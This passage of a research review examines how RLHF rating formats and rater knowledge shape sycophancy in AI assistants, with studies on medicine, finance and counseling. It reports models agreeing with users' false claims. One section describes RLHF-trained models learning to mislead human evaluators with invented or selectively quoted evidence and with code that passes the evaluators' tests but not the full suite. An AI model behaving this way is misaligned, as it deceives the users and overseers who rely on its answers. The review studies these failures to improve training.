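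The fall in HH-RLHF may partly reflect how Anthropic collected the data. According to *Distributional Preference Learning*, Anthropic asked raters for the harmlessness part of the dataset to prefer responses that did not go along with harmful requests. If Bhattacharjee and colleagues' sample included these conversations, many of its high-stakes pairs would come from raters whose instructions favored the less agreeable response.

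AI judges also seem to respond to an emphasis on safety. To find values that might make a judge reward sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet which of two answers a judge who strongly prioritized a given value would prefer. Across 20 scenarios, it picked the sycophantic answer 90% of the time for empathy and 55% of the time for safety, the lowest figure among the 200 values tested. This is weak evidence because it is one model's guess about a hypothetical judge, but it suggests that developers who care about users' welfare may encourage much more agreement if they emphasize empathy than if they emphasize safety.

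### Whether the subject matters

The subject of risk might itself make assistants more or less sycophantic, apart from any effect of preference data. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 debatable questions, ten each on hobbies, social relationships, medicine and mental health. They also rewrote each question as statements that expressed different degrees of certainty. Two language models scored the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

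Responses were a little less sycophantic on the two health topics. In the fitted model, the odds of a higher sycophancy score were about 1.5 times as high for hobbies as for medicine, and nearly 5 times as high for GPT-4o as for GPT-5. Topic had "only a small impact", according to the summary on the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* page.

The user's phrasing mattered far more. Replies showed almost no sycophancy when the user asked a question but much more when the user stated the same claim, especially if the user sounded convinced. These effects persisted on the health topics. So someone who says the rice will be fine is probably more likely to get a sycophantic reply than someone who asks whether it is safe.

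Sycophancy can vary greatly between individual questions even when their broad topic has little effect. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) measured how much sycophancy on medical questions varied between questions and between models. In conversations of several turns, a question one standard deviation above average had about 16 times the odds of a sycophantic response, compared with 5.6 times for a model one standard deviation above average. In single exchanges, the figures were 67 and 3.2. With variation this large, ten questions per topic may be too few to show that the small difference Dubois and colleagues found comes from the topic rather than the particular questions they wrote.

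*Why LLMs Give In* also found that, in the longer conversations, the odds of sycophancy were 2.62 times higher when the user claimed to be a physician than when the user was a layperson. Deferring to a physician may be reasonable when the assistant is unsure, but it is dangerous when the physician is wrong.

In finance, sycophancy seems to depend on the kind of pressure. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on agentic financial tasks. Performance fell only slightly or modestly when users disputed the right answer, less than earlier work on other subjects would suggest. However, most models failed when the input included information about the user's preferences that contradicted the right answer, a problem that a test using only objections would have missed.

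Sycophancy in reward models also varies by type of question. In tests by Fein and colleagues, all five models favored a user's wrong suggestion more often on math than on general knowledge. The rates were 51% on math and 12% on general knowledge for Skywork-Llama-8B, and 76% and 27% for the AllenAI model. None of the four collections isolates questions about risk, so the rate for those could be higher or lower than any of these.

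### Choosing between medical answers

Of the studies that have shown medical advice to ordinary people, *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) came closest to the pairwise comparisons that developers use. The researchers showed 100 adults on a large campus in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's viral diarrhea and a tension headache. In each pair, the two chatbots asked similar questions and reached the same correct diagnosis. One then recommended what clinical guidelines advise. The other recommended a treatment that Indian patients often receive unnecessarily: antibiotics for the cold, an antidiarrheal for the toddler and an injection for the headache.

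When asked which advice they would accept, most participants preferred the chatbot that overtreated. This isn't strictly sycophancy, because the patients in the conversations had not asked for these treatments, but it shows how raters' expectations can lead them to mistake a worse answer for better care. A misconception that raters share with the user would have a similar effect. The harm is also hard for raters to see, because antibiotic resistance builds up slowly and mostly affects other people.

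The researchers then showed another 100 adults the overtreating chatbot alongside one that gave the guideline advice with a short explanation. For the toddler, the second chatbot explained that antidiarrheal medicine can stop diarrhea quickly but is not recommended for children under two. Preferences shifted towards the guideline advice among both more and less educated participants. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that corrections scored much better with an explanation than without one. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction, because the two groups were convenience samples of different people.

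Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked people to judge answers to questions from an online health service, one at a time. The answers came from the service's doctors or from GPT-3, now a very old model. Physicians had sorted the GPT-3 answers into high and low accuracy. Participants who didn't know the source judged 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They also said they were about as likely to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors' advice.

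Lay people may be better at recognizing bad medical advice than these results suggest, because some answers labeled inaccurate may have been better than their labels imply. Physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them lower than the doctors' answers, while six other physicians who didn't know found no significant difference.

Other studies found that people were more discerning. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated answers to messages from people with cancer. They found the chatbot about as trustworthy as physicians on general education. On medical decisions, they rated 49% of its answers as slightly trustworthy or not trustworthy, compared with 7% of physicians' answers. The patients were therefore more critical of the chatbot where the stakes were probably higher.

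*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared medication advice from physicians and ChatGPT. Evaluators classed as beginner, advanced and expert all preferred the physicians' answer in at least 97% of 70 cases, but they agreed poorly about which answers contained factual errors. They found errors in 46% (beginner), 33% (advanced) and 56% (expert) of ChatGPT's answers. Less experienced raters can therefore make the same choice as an expert without noticing the same mistakes. This matters little when one source is better in nearly every way, but such raters may choose the wrong answer when a pair differs only in one hidden error.

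Hiring experts would help with such errors, though presentation sways experts too. *MedArena* (2026) collects clinicians' choices between pairs of answers to medical questions. The clinicians often cited depth, detail and clarity as reasons for their choices, and formatting such as bold text and lists significantly influenced them. *MedArena* warns that wrong but persuasive answers could win too often.

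Physicians also disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases in HealthBench, a large test of AI answers to health questions, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). Some of this may be reasonable disagreement about what makes a good answer, but a reward model trained on the physicians' choices would still receive conflicting signals.

### Judging advice about money and distress

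Financial advice poses similar problems, because the person who needs it usually can't tell how good it is. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had participants play investors with set goals, discuss four stocks with an AI advisor and rank the stocks. They compared these rankings with an expert's using a correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

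In one part of the study, 31 participants used both a conscientious advisor and an extroverted one that was also designed to be more agreeable. They were more willing to use the extroverted advisor (5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.9), but their rankings matched the expert's less well after using it (a correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.26).

The evidence that participants liked the extroverted advisor more is stronger than the evidence that it gave worse advice. The study reports a statistically significant difference in willingness to use the advisors, but not in the quality of the rankings. Participants also risked only imaginary money, and the advisor was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Another result supports the broader point that people judge quality poorly. Giving the advisor the investor's goals raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.31, but participants rated the two versions about the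 same on everything except how much financial information they provided.

An emotionally supportive reply may be risky because it encourages someone to act on a distorted view of events. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) collected posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, and had GPT-5.6 respond either in its default style or in the role of a friend or therapist. Replies in both roles were more soothing than the default replies. The friend replies also endorsed the user's view of events more often than the default, while the therapist replies did so less often and offered more alternative interpretations.

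The researchers then compared 94 lay raters with two clinically trained ones. A majority of lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked (60%), and 86% of the instances of soothing. The 60% figure is imprecise, and the trained raters themselves agreed only moderately about endorsement. Endorsing someone's view isn't always a mistake, because the person may really have suffered an injustice.

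Lay raters found the friend and therapist responses about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. So they neither penalized the friend's extra endorsement nor clearly rewarded it. Training on ratings like these would do little to discourage endorsement if some other part of training encouraged it.

Specialized preference data might provide a better signal. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) trained reward models on comparisons between counseling responses, and these models predicted preferences in a counseling test set much better than leading general reward models did. Two therapists who checked 200 samples agreed on 174 (87%), well above the agreement that Ouyang and colleagues found among raters of general answers. But the test set came from the same dataset as the training data, so the result doesn't show that these reward models would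 favor responses that help people more in the long run.

No experiment seems to have varied the rating format on risk questions while keeping the questions, answers and raters the same. Raghunath and colleagues asked people to choose between two answers, while Shekar and colleagues and Chi and colleagues collected separate ratings. These studies also differ in their topics, answers and participants, so comparing their results can't show whether another format would have led people to better judgments.

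## Pairwise choice compared with other ways of asking raters

Raters can judge the same answers differently when the format changes, but no one seems to have tested whether another format would make them reward sycophancy less. That test would require people to judge pairs in which only one answer is sycophantic, under at least two formats. None of the studies that compare formats did this. They mostly measured how consistent people were, or how easily an answer's style swayed an AI judge.

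### What each format records

Suppose a rater who has never heard of the toxin reads the two answers about the rice and finds answer A, which says the rice is safe, slightly more useful. The table shows what this rater might enter.

| Format | What the rater does | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks the better of two answers | A |
| Choice with a tie option | Picks one or marks them equal | Equal |
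| Strength scale | Picks one and says by how much | A slightly better |
| Separate scores | Scores each answer alone, say from 1 to 7 | A: 6, B: 6 |
| Score per quality | Scores correctness, helpfulness and so on | Correctness: 4 and 4; helpfulness: 4 and 3 |
| Choice among four | Picks the best of four answers, as in Community Alignment | A third answer that also calls the rice safe |

The forced choice records a slight preference for A the same way as a strong one. The strength scale shows that the preference was weak, and the separate scores for each quality show that the rater saw no difference in correctness. Developers often collect preference strength but, as Lambert notes, train only on which response the rater chose.

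A tie option has a similar problem, because the Bradley-Terry loss needs a winner. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) let judges mark two answers as equal, then dropped those pairs from training. Suppose 70 of 100 raters call the rice answers equal, 18 prefer A and 12 prefer B. Without the ties, the split is 60:40 and the score gap is 0.405, as if all 100 had chosen and 60 had picked A. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side would give a split of 53:47 and a gap of 0.12. If the policy starts out agreeing half the time and β = 5, agreement would rise to 65% with the ties counted this way and 88% with them dropped.

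Some developers leave out the tie option on purpose. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) did so in *HelpSteer2-Preference* to stop raters from avoiding a choice and make them look harder at small differences. That makes sense if the small differences are real improvements, but if two answers look equally good to a rater who can't check them, looking harder may only lead the rater to choose the friendlier one.

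### Why developers ask for comparisons

Pairwise comparisons are quick, and they don't require raters to share a scale. A rater who gives most answers a 7 and one who never goes above 5 can still prefer the same answer.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested these advantages on seven tasks, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to compare pairs, then converted the numbers into comparisons. Comparing took less time on all seven tasks. It also produced fewer errors on the five tasks with right answers and less disagreement on the two without. People who estimated distances between cities got the order wrong 46% of the time, while people who directly picked the longer distance were wrong 17% of the time. The gap was smaller for ages in photographs (17% and 13%), and disagreement about product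 slogans barely differed (31% and 29%). Counting spelling mistakes took a median of 525 seconds, while picking the paragraphs with more mistakes took 144.

A comparison carries less information than a numerical score, so comparisons can be less noisy than scores and still give less accurate estimates. In Shah and colleagues' model, n scores spread evenly over d items give an average squared error of dσ²/n, where σ is the noise in a single score. The error from comparisons shrinks at the same rate as n grows, but it depends on the noise in comparisons and on a multiplier set by how far apart the items are. Comparisons are therefore more accurate only when they are sufficiently less noisy than scores. Shah and colleagues advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing.

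Choosing among several items can be efficient too. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) had people pick the most and least positive of four terms. An average of three judgments per term gave results as reliable as ten ordinary ratings per term. The task was simpler than judging advice, and picking only the best of four answers provides less information than also picking the worst.

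These advantages all come from reducing random error. A misconception that many raters share causes systematic error, so a less noisy format would measure their preference for the wrong answer more precisely.

High agreement can also come partly from how developers clean the data. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on their strength scale with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.489 in the raw data and 0.878 after cleaning, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness scores from the earlier HelpSteer2 dataset. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that agreement on its scores also tended to be low at first and improved after at least two people reviewed each annotation.

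Wang and colleagues cleaned the comparisons by keeping the three most similar judgments of each pair, averaging them and rounding the result. They dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. Suppose three raters find A better by 1, 1 and 2 points, while two who know about the toxin find B better by 3 points each. The average of all five slightly favors B, but the cleaning rule discards the two informed judgments and records A as slightly better. This may be rare, but a procedure that raises agreement can remove the judgments that count against a popular mistake.

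### When scores and choices disagree

Bansal and colleagues had 13 crowdworkers score 1,000 answers on a scale of 1 to 7, and another 13 compare the same answers in 500 pairs. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined three of the four judgments. They then checked whether the higher-scored answer in each pair was also the one people chose.

For human raters, the two formats gave conflicting verdicts on 59.4% of pairs. When GPT-3.5 did both tasks on a larger set, the rate was 58%. Most of the human conflicts were mild. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while in 14.2% the two formats produced opposite winners. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time. Overall, the formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs, which is not much better than the roughly 33% expected from unrelated verdicts with the same proportions of ties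 and wins.

Some of this conflict must come from ordinary disagreement between people. When Bansal and colleagues compared one rater's choices with the majority choice of three others, the two agreed only 62.7% of the time, even counting a tie called by just one side as half an agreement. So two groups using the same format would also have conflicted fairly often. The study doesn't report how often, so it's hard to say how much of the 59.4% is due to the format.

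A further test kept the 1-to-7 scale but presented the two answers together. Converting these scores into winners and ties gave results that conflicted with those from separate scoring on 58% of 500 pairs. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers side by side. Their description doesn't make clear whether people or GPT-3.5 gave these scores, and this test is missing the same baseline.

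The examples don't show that comparing answers consistently draws raters' attention away from accuracy, a pattern that would matter for sycophancy. In one example, people who compared the answers preferred the denser one, while people who scored that answer on its own marked it down for density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite case, in which raters gave denser answers higher scores but preferred accuracy when comparing.

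Scores and choices were much closer in HelpSteer2, where the same raters scored both answers on several qualities before choosing between them. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. This may be partly because raters tried to be consistent with the scores they had just given, and because data cleaning removed outliers. Even so, raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Raters comparing two answers can evidently notice differences that a five-point scale misses, although these could be in tone as well as in substance.

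*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compared several ways of having people evaluate chatbots and found that each worked well in some cases and poorly in others. Having raters choose between two replies at each turn was good for tracking changes in quality during a conversation. Having them rate one chatbot at a time worked well for telling apart similar chatbots that differed slightly in quality.

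### How style sways AI judges

The clearest evidence that pairwise comparison gives style too much influence comes from language models acting as judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They recorded which of two answers each model preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer in a new style without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes, and checked whether the judge changed its verdict.

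| Style added to the losing answer | Verdict changed: pairwise | Verdict changed: separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy and complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Polite and supportive | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Tripathi and colleagues call the polite style "sycophancy", but the rewriting added courtesy and encouragement, not agreement with a false belief. The result for assertive answers is more direct evidence about overconfidence, because the rewriting prompt asked for a tone that left no room for doubt.

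Separate scores might resist style partly because they are coarse, but that isn't the whole explanation. When two answers followed the same formatting instructions equally well, the models gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score would be hard to sway, but also not very useful. However, Tripathi and colleagues also tested answers that broke some of the instructions. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of pairwise judgments, especially when it had broken only one or two instructions, while accuracy with separate scores held steady.

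Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that whether comparing answers or scoring them separately works better depends on the answers. On ordinary chatbot answers, GPT-4o matched human preferences 69% of the time when comparing and 52% when scoring separately. Separate scoring did better on pairs in which one answer looked good but didn't do what the user asked. On those pairs, GPT-3.5 was right 36% of the time when comparing and 52% when scoring separately, but the gap was small for the more capable GPT-4o (86% and 88%). Newer judges may therefore be less vulnerable.

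Jeong and colleagues also read 100 explanations that accompanied wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the model correctly described the worse answer's flaw but chose that answer anyway. To fix this, they had the model assess each answer alone before comparing them, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the misleading pairs to 54% and left its results on ordinary pairs about the same. HelpSteer2's raters worked in a similar order, but no one has tested whether this makes people less likely to choose a polished but wrong answer.

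Neither experiment seems to have been repeated with human raters. Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that assertive wording sways people too, but that evidence doesn't show that such wording sways them more in comparisons. AI judges can also favor different answers than people do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a small check in which two people judged 30 pairs that differed in formatting. Four of the five AI judges favored headings, bullets and bold text more than the people did. The results therefore matter mainly where developers use AI judges to label training data.

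### How much each click should count

The Bradley-Terry loss counts a slight preference as fully as a strong one, though the slight preference may be less reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to their own questions, one written with access to personal details and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first rated one answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had rated one "slightly better".

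As a rough model, suppose a rater picks a given answer with probability p each time they see a pair, independently of their earlier choice. Ignoring ties, they pick the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 73.9% repeat rate for emphatic choices then implies a p of about 0.85 for the favored answer and a score gap of 1.7. The 58.6% rate for slight choices implies a p of about 0.71 and a gap of 0.88, so an emphatic choice would reflect about twice the gap of a slight one.

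The study wasn't about sycophancy, and it had so few repeats that the difference between the two rates could easily be chance. It nevertheless trained and tested its reward model only on the "much better" pairs, which left 291 of 673 clear preferences. Discarding slight preferences loses a lot of data, and it would not correct for a false belief that raters hold firmly.

Weighting is a less drastic option. Wang and colleagues assigned a strength m of 1, 2 or 3 to each comparison and tried two changes to the loss. With d again the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, they are

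margin loss = ln(1 + e^(−(d − m)))

weighted loss = m · ln(1 + e^(−d))

Meta tried the margin loss for Llama 2. The weighted loss has the same effect as repeating a strong comparison two or three times. If 60 raters find answer A slightly better, 40 find answer B much better, and each strong preference counts three times, the effective vote is 60 to 120. The fitted gap changes from 0.405 in favor of A to 0.69 in favor of B, so weighting would give the informed raters' alarm more influence. But it would make things worse if the raters who believed the rice was safe expressed stronger preferences.

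Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer also brings back the problem that raters may use the same scale differently. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons through two companies for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Raters from one company mostly called an answer "better", while those from the other gave many more slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, although the second company's prompts may also have been easier, so the answers differed less.

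Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons can't always identify the best model if they record only which response is better and not by how much. For example, one assistant might be better on the rice question and another at wording a birthday message. A developer who cares most about safety and one who cares most about style could agree on the winner for each prompt and still want different assistants. Their comparison data would be identical, so no method of training on it could satisfy both.

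Whitfill and Slocum measured importance by asking people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected over 25,000 judgments. Raters said this took 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice. The researchers then trained the score gap to match the stated amount by minimizing the squared difference. Compared with DPO, this method favored the preferred answer slightly more often when the answers differed in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and less often when they differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%). This shift could help with questions about risk, but only if raters recognize the danger, since someone who thinks the rice is safe wouldn't pay anything to replace answer A.

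### Reward models trained on different formats

HelpSteer2 raters gave both scores and preferences for the same answers, which allows a fairly direct test of the two formats. Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training data and method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Scores on five qualities | 92.4% |
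| Comparisons, all counted alike | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted loss | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

The differences are small, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in it. Combining the two kinds of data worked best. But RewardBench doesn't test whether a reward model scores answers higher for agreeing with a mistaken user, so two models with the same accuracy on it could differ in sycophancy.

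Asking about named qualities made a larger difference in a later experiment in *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Raters had written a paragraph of feedback on each answer, and a language model turned this feedback into yes-or-no judgments, such as whether the information was accurate. The team kept a judgment only if all three raters had mentioned a similar quality. They trained a reward model to predict these judgments and compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences over the same prompts and answers.

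The new model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, compared with 78.5% for the Bradley-Terry model. Nearly all of the gain came from the hard pairs, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The new model scored 80.5% on these, against 64.2% for the Bradley-Terry model. On the easy pairs, where style favors the right answer, it scored slightly lower, 85.5% against 89.2%. It seems to have relied less on style, which is an encouraging sign that it would be misled less often by answers that sound better than they are.

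The comparison slightly favored the new model, because the team told it which quality to judge in each category of the test. When they always told it to judge accuracy, it still scored 79.6% on the hard pairs, but its lead on a second benchmark, JudgeBench, fell from 7.4 points to 2. On pairs where people had marked only one answer as containing incorrect information, the Bradley-Terry model was slightly better at picking the other answer (91.5% against 89.4%). The team mentions matching users' beliefs as a known fault of reward models but didn't test for it.

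Which format appears better can also depend on how researchers evaluate the trained policy. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, training on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and training on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers separately, the gains were 4.3 points for comparisons and 5 for scores. An experiment on sycophancy would avoid this problem by counting how often the policy endorses false claims, instead of asking people which answers they like.

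Asking about correctness separately is probably the most promising change for mixed pairs, since it lets a rater prefer an answer's tone without also calling the answer accurate. But it can't supply knowledge the rater lacks. Someone who has never heard of the toxin may mark the correction as the inaccurate answer, and the reward model would then learn that mistake as a judgment about accuracy.

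## What raters are told, how long they have and what they can check

Raters who judge accuracy separately still miss most factual errors, and seem to miss more when an answer sounds confident. Researchers have tried several remedies, including giving raters search tools, training them, rewording the questions and showing them the consequences of an answer. Search tools and simulated consequences have the most promising results so far. But only two of these experiments measured sycophancy itself, and in both an AI judge supplied the training feedback.

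### How confident wording hides errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, and another scored overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then checked some answers more carefully themselves. The table shows how many answers the crowdworkers and the researchers each marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

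| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers, finding the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked only about 300 answers across five styles (the other two varied how complex the language was), so the differences between styles in their column are imprecise. The gap between the two columns is more certain, at least for the assertive answers.

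The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to check both answers for seven kinds of error, and many probably didn't look facts up.

Asking raters about correctness separately doesn't fully isolate it from their other impressions of an answer. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt. Raters marked these answers as factually wrong more often, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of what the prompt asked.

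The evidence that raters prefer assertive answers is weaker. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), but good answers may simply sound more assertive. Cautious answers got the lowest scores, perhaps partly because the instruction to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. In an earlier experiment in the same study, refusing lowered an answer's score more than any other fault did, and much more than factual errors did.

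Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. They call this result preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. The result fits the finding that reward models penalize hedges.

### When training finds the errors that people miss

If people approve of convincing mistakes, training on their approval could make a model's mistakes more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

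People judged whether the model's work from before and after RLHF was correct. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier human judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
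| Programming, two simple tests of each program | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from the model getting different questions wrong. In the first row, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing.

The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence more convincingly, and they contradicted themselves less when defending a wrong answer. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on writing a few tests. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

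The time limit may have contributed to these mistakes, but it applied only to the people who evaluated the models. The training reward in the first row came from people who had judged arguments without a time limit, and training on it still made wrong answers much more convincing. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so we can't tell from their results how many more errors people would catch with an hour per question. When they rewarded models for actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the main problem.

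No user stated an opinion in these tasks, so the study measured approval of wrong answers rather than sycophancy. But a policy that learns which mistakes people miss could also learn to repeat misconceptions that users and raters share.

### Letting raters look things up

The most direct remedy is to give raters a way to find out who is right. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested this while building a series of reward models for Skywork AI. They started from one reward model, had annotators check further comparisons under three conditions, and measured how much the resulting data improved the model's average benchmark score.

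| What annotators could use | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Guidance and a list of desired qualities as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | +3.2 |

A language model wrote separate guidance for each comparison, covering the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what qualities users would want, and how to judge that particular pair. The full protocol required annotators to use a search engine for tasks that involved fact-checking. They could also consult AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves.

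The three conditions used different sets of comparisons. Before the experiment, reward models trained on each set differed by up to 0.6 points, so the data could account for the 0.4-point gain from plain judgments, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that. Annotators got search engines, AI assistants and stricter rules all together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the larger gain. In a related test, labels from AI judges without human guidance added only 0.1 points, so handing the whole task to AI would probably not have worked as well.

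Liu and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy. Their score is an average across general benchmarks, and a reward model can score high on such benchmarks and still be sycophantic. The Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, for example, often sided with a user's wrong suggestion.

Still, looking things up could have a large effect on mixed pairs, where it doesn't take many changed minds to reverse the majority preference. Suppose that 60 raters in 100 choose the answer that calls the rice safe, and that a search leads 20 of them to change their minds. The split is then 40:60, and the score gap changes from 0.405 in favour of agreement to 0.405 in favour of correction. If the policy starts out agreeing half the time and β = 5, it would agree 12% of the time after training instead of 88%.

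The main drawback of careful human annotation is that it takes a long time, which is partly why Liu and colleagues ran their comparison on only the first of eight rounds of data collection. For most of their data they used AI judges, guided where possible by similar examples that people had already checked. Adding those examples improved the reward model by 0.9 points over unguided AI labels. This takes much less human time than having people check every comparison, but an AI judge that shares the user's misconception could still apply it to many comparisons.

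### Telling raters to put truth first

It would be easy to instruct raters to value truth above everything else, but it is unclear whether this would change their choices. The closest evidence comes from people who said what they valued before rating answers but were not told to value truth.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 1,396 people from the PRISM dataset. These people first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and helpfulness, then scored responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. The researchers measured a feature of the text to stand for each quality, and let its weight depend on the person's priorities:

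weight for person i = β + γSᵢ

Here β is the average weight, and Sᵢ is how much importance person i gave the quality relative to the others. If people reward what they say they value, γ should be positive. It averaged 0.09 points across the seven qualities, too small to distinguish from zero.

By comparison, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points, even though the survey hadn't asked about length. People also thought longer responses were more factual and informative. Phrases expressing caution had almost no effect on ratings.

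People may still have been sincere, because the measured features were crude. The one for factuality just counted numbers and capitalized words such as names, and a false answer can contain plenty of both. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how other participants perceived each language model. People who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it, with an average γ of 0.93.

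Raters who put truth first may well reward answers that seem true to them. This helps when they can spot a falsehood, but not when they believe a mistake in an assertive answer. Most raters would also learn nothing new from a general instruction to put truth first, since participants rated the importance of factuality at 88.7 out of 100 on average. The study measured neither factual correctness nor sycophancy.

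More concrete instructions might work better. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave less weight to length, even when the researchers counted only comments from earlier conversations. Their relative priorities among the seven abstract qualities added no detectable information about how much weight they gave length. By analogy, telling raters to "look up the user's main claim before you choose" may change their choices more than telling them to "value the truth". Chen and colleagues didn't test either kind of instruction.

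Hosking and colleagues found some evidence that a checklist affects raters' overall scores. The scores followed specific errors more closely when raters had first checked for those errors than when they hadn't seen the checklist. The researchers attribute this to priming, meaning that the checklist made raters think about the errors. But some of the difference would arise anyway, because one person's error marks and overall score reflect the same impression of the answer. Checking for errors also cost twice as much per pair as giving an overall score, and raters still left most factual errors unmarked.

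### Training raters and rewording the question

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that raters compare answers by some underlying score, but it doesn't specify what the score should measure. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to judge by the quantity that a learning algorithm assumes they use.

In one study, people watched pairs of short clips from a simple game and chose one clip from each pair. In the game, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People could compare the points scored within each clip or how good the driver's decisions were. These criteria can favor different clips, for example when a vehicle collects coins while driving away from its destination.

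The researchers taught one group of ten people to count points and another to judge decisions by working out how far each clip fell short of the best possible play. After practising with feedback, both groups made choices that fit their method significantly better than an untrained group's choices did. In a second game, people still applied the training in counting points, but the training in judging decisions had no clear effect. The researchers suspect that learning the harder method and then a new game tired people out.

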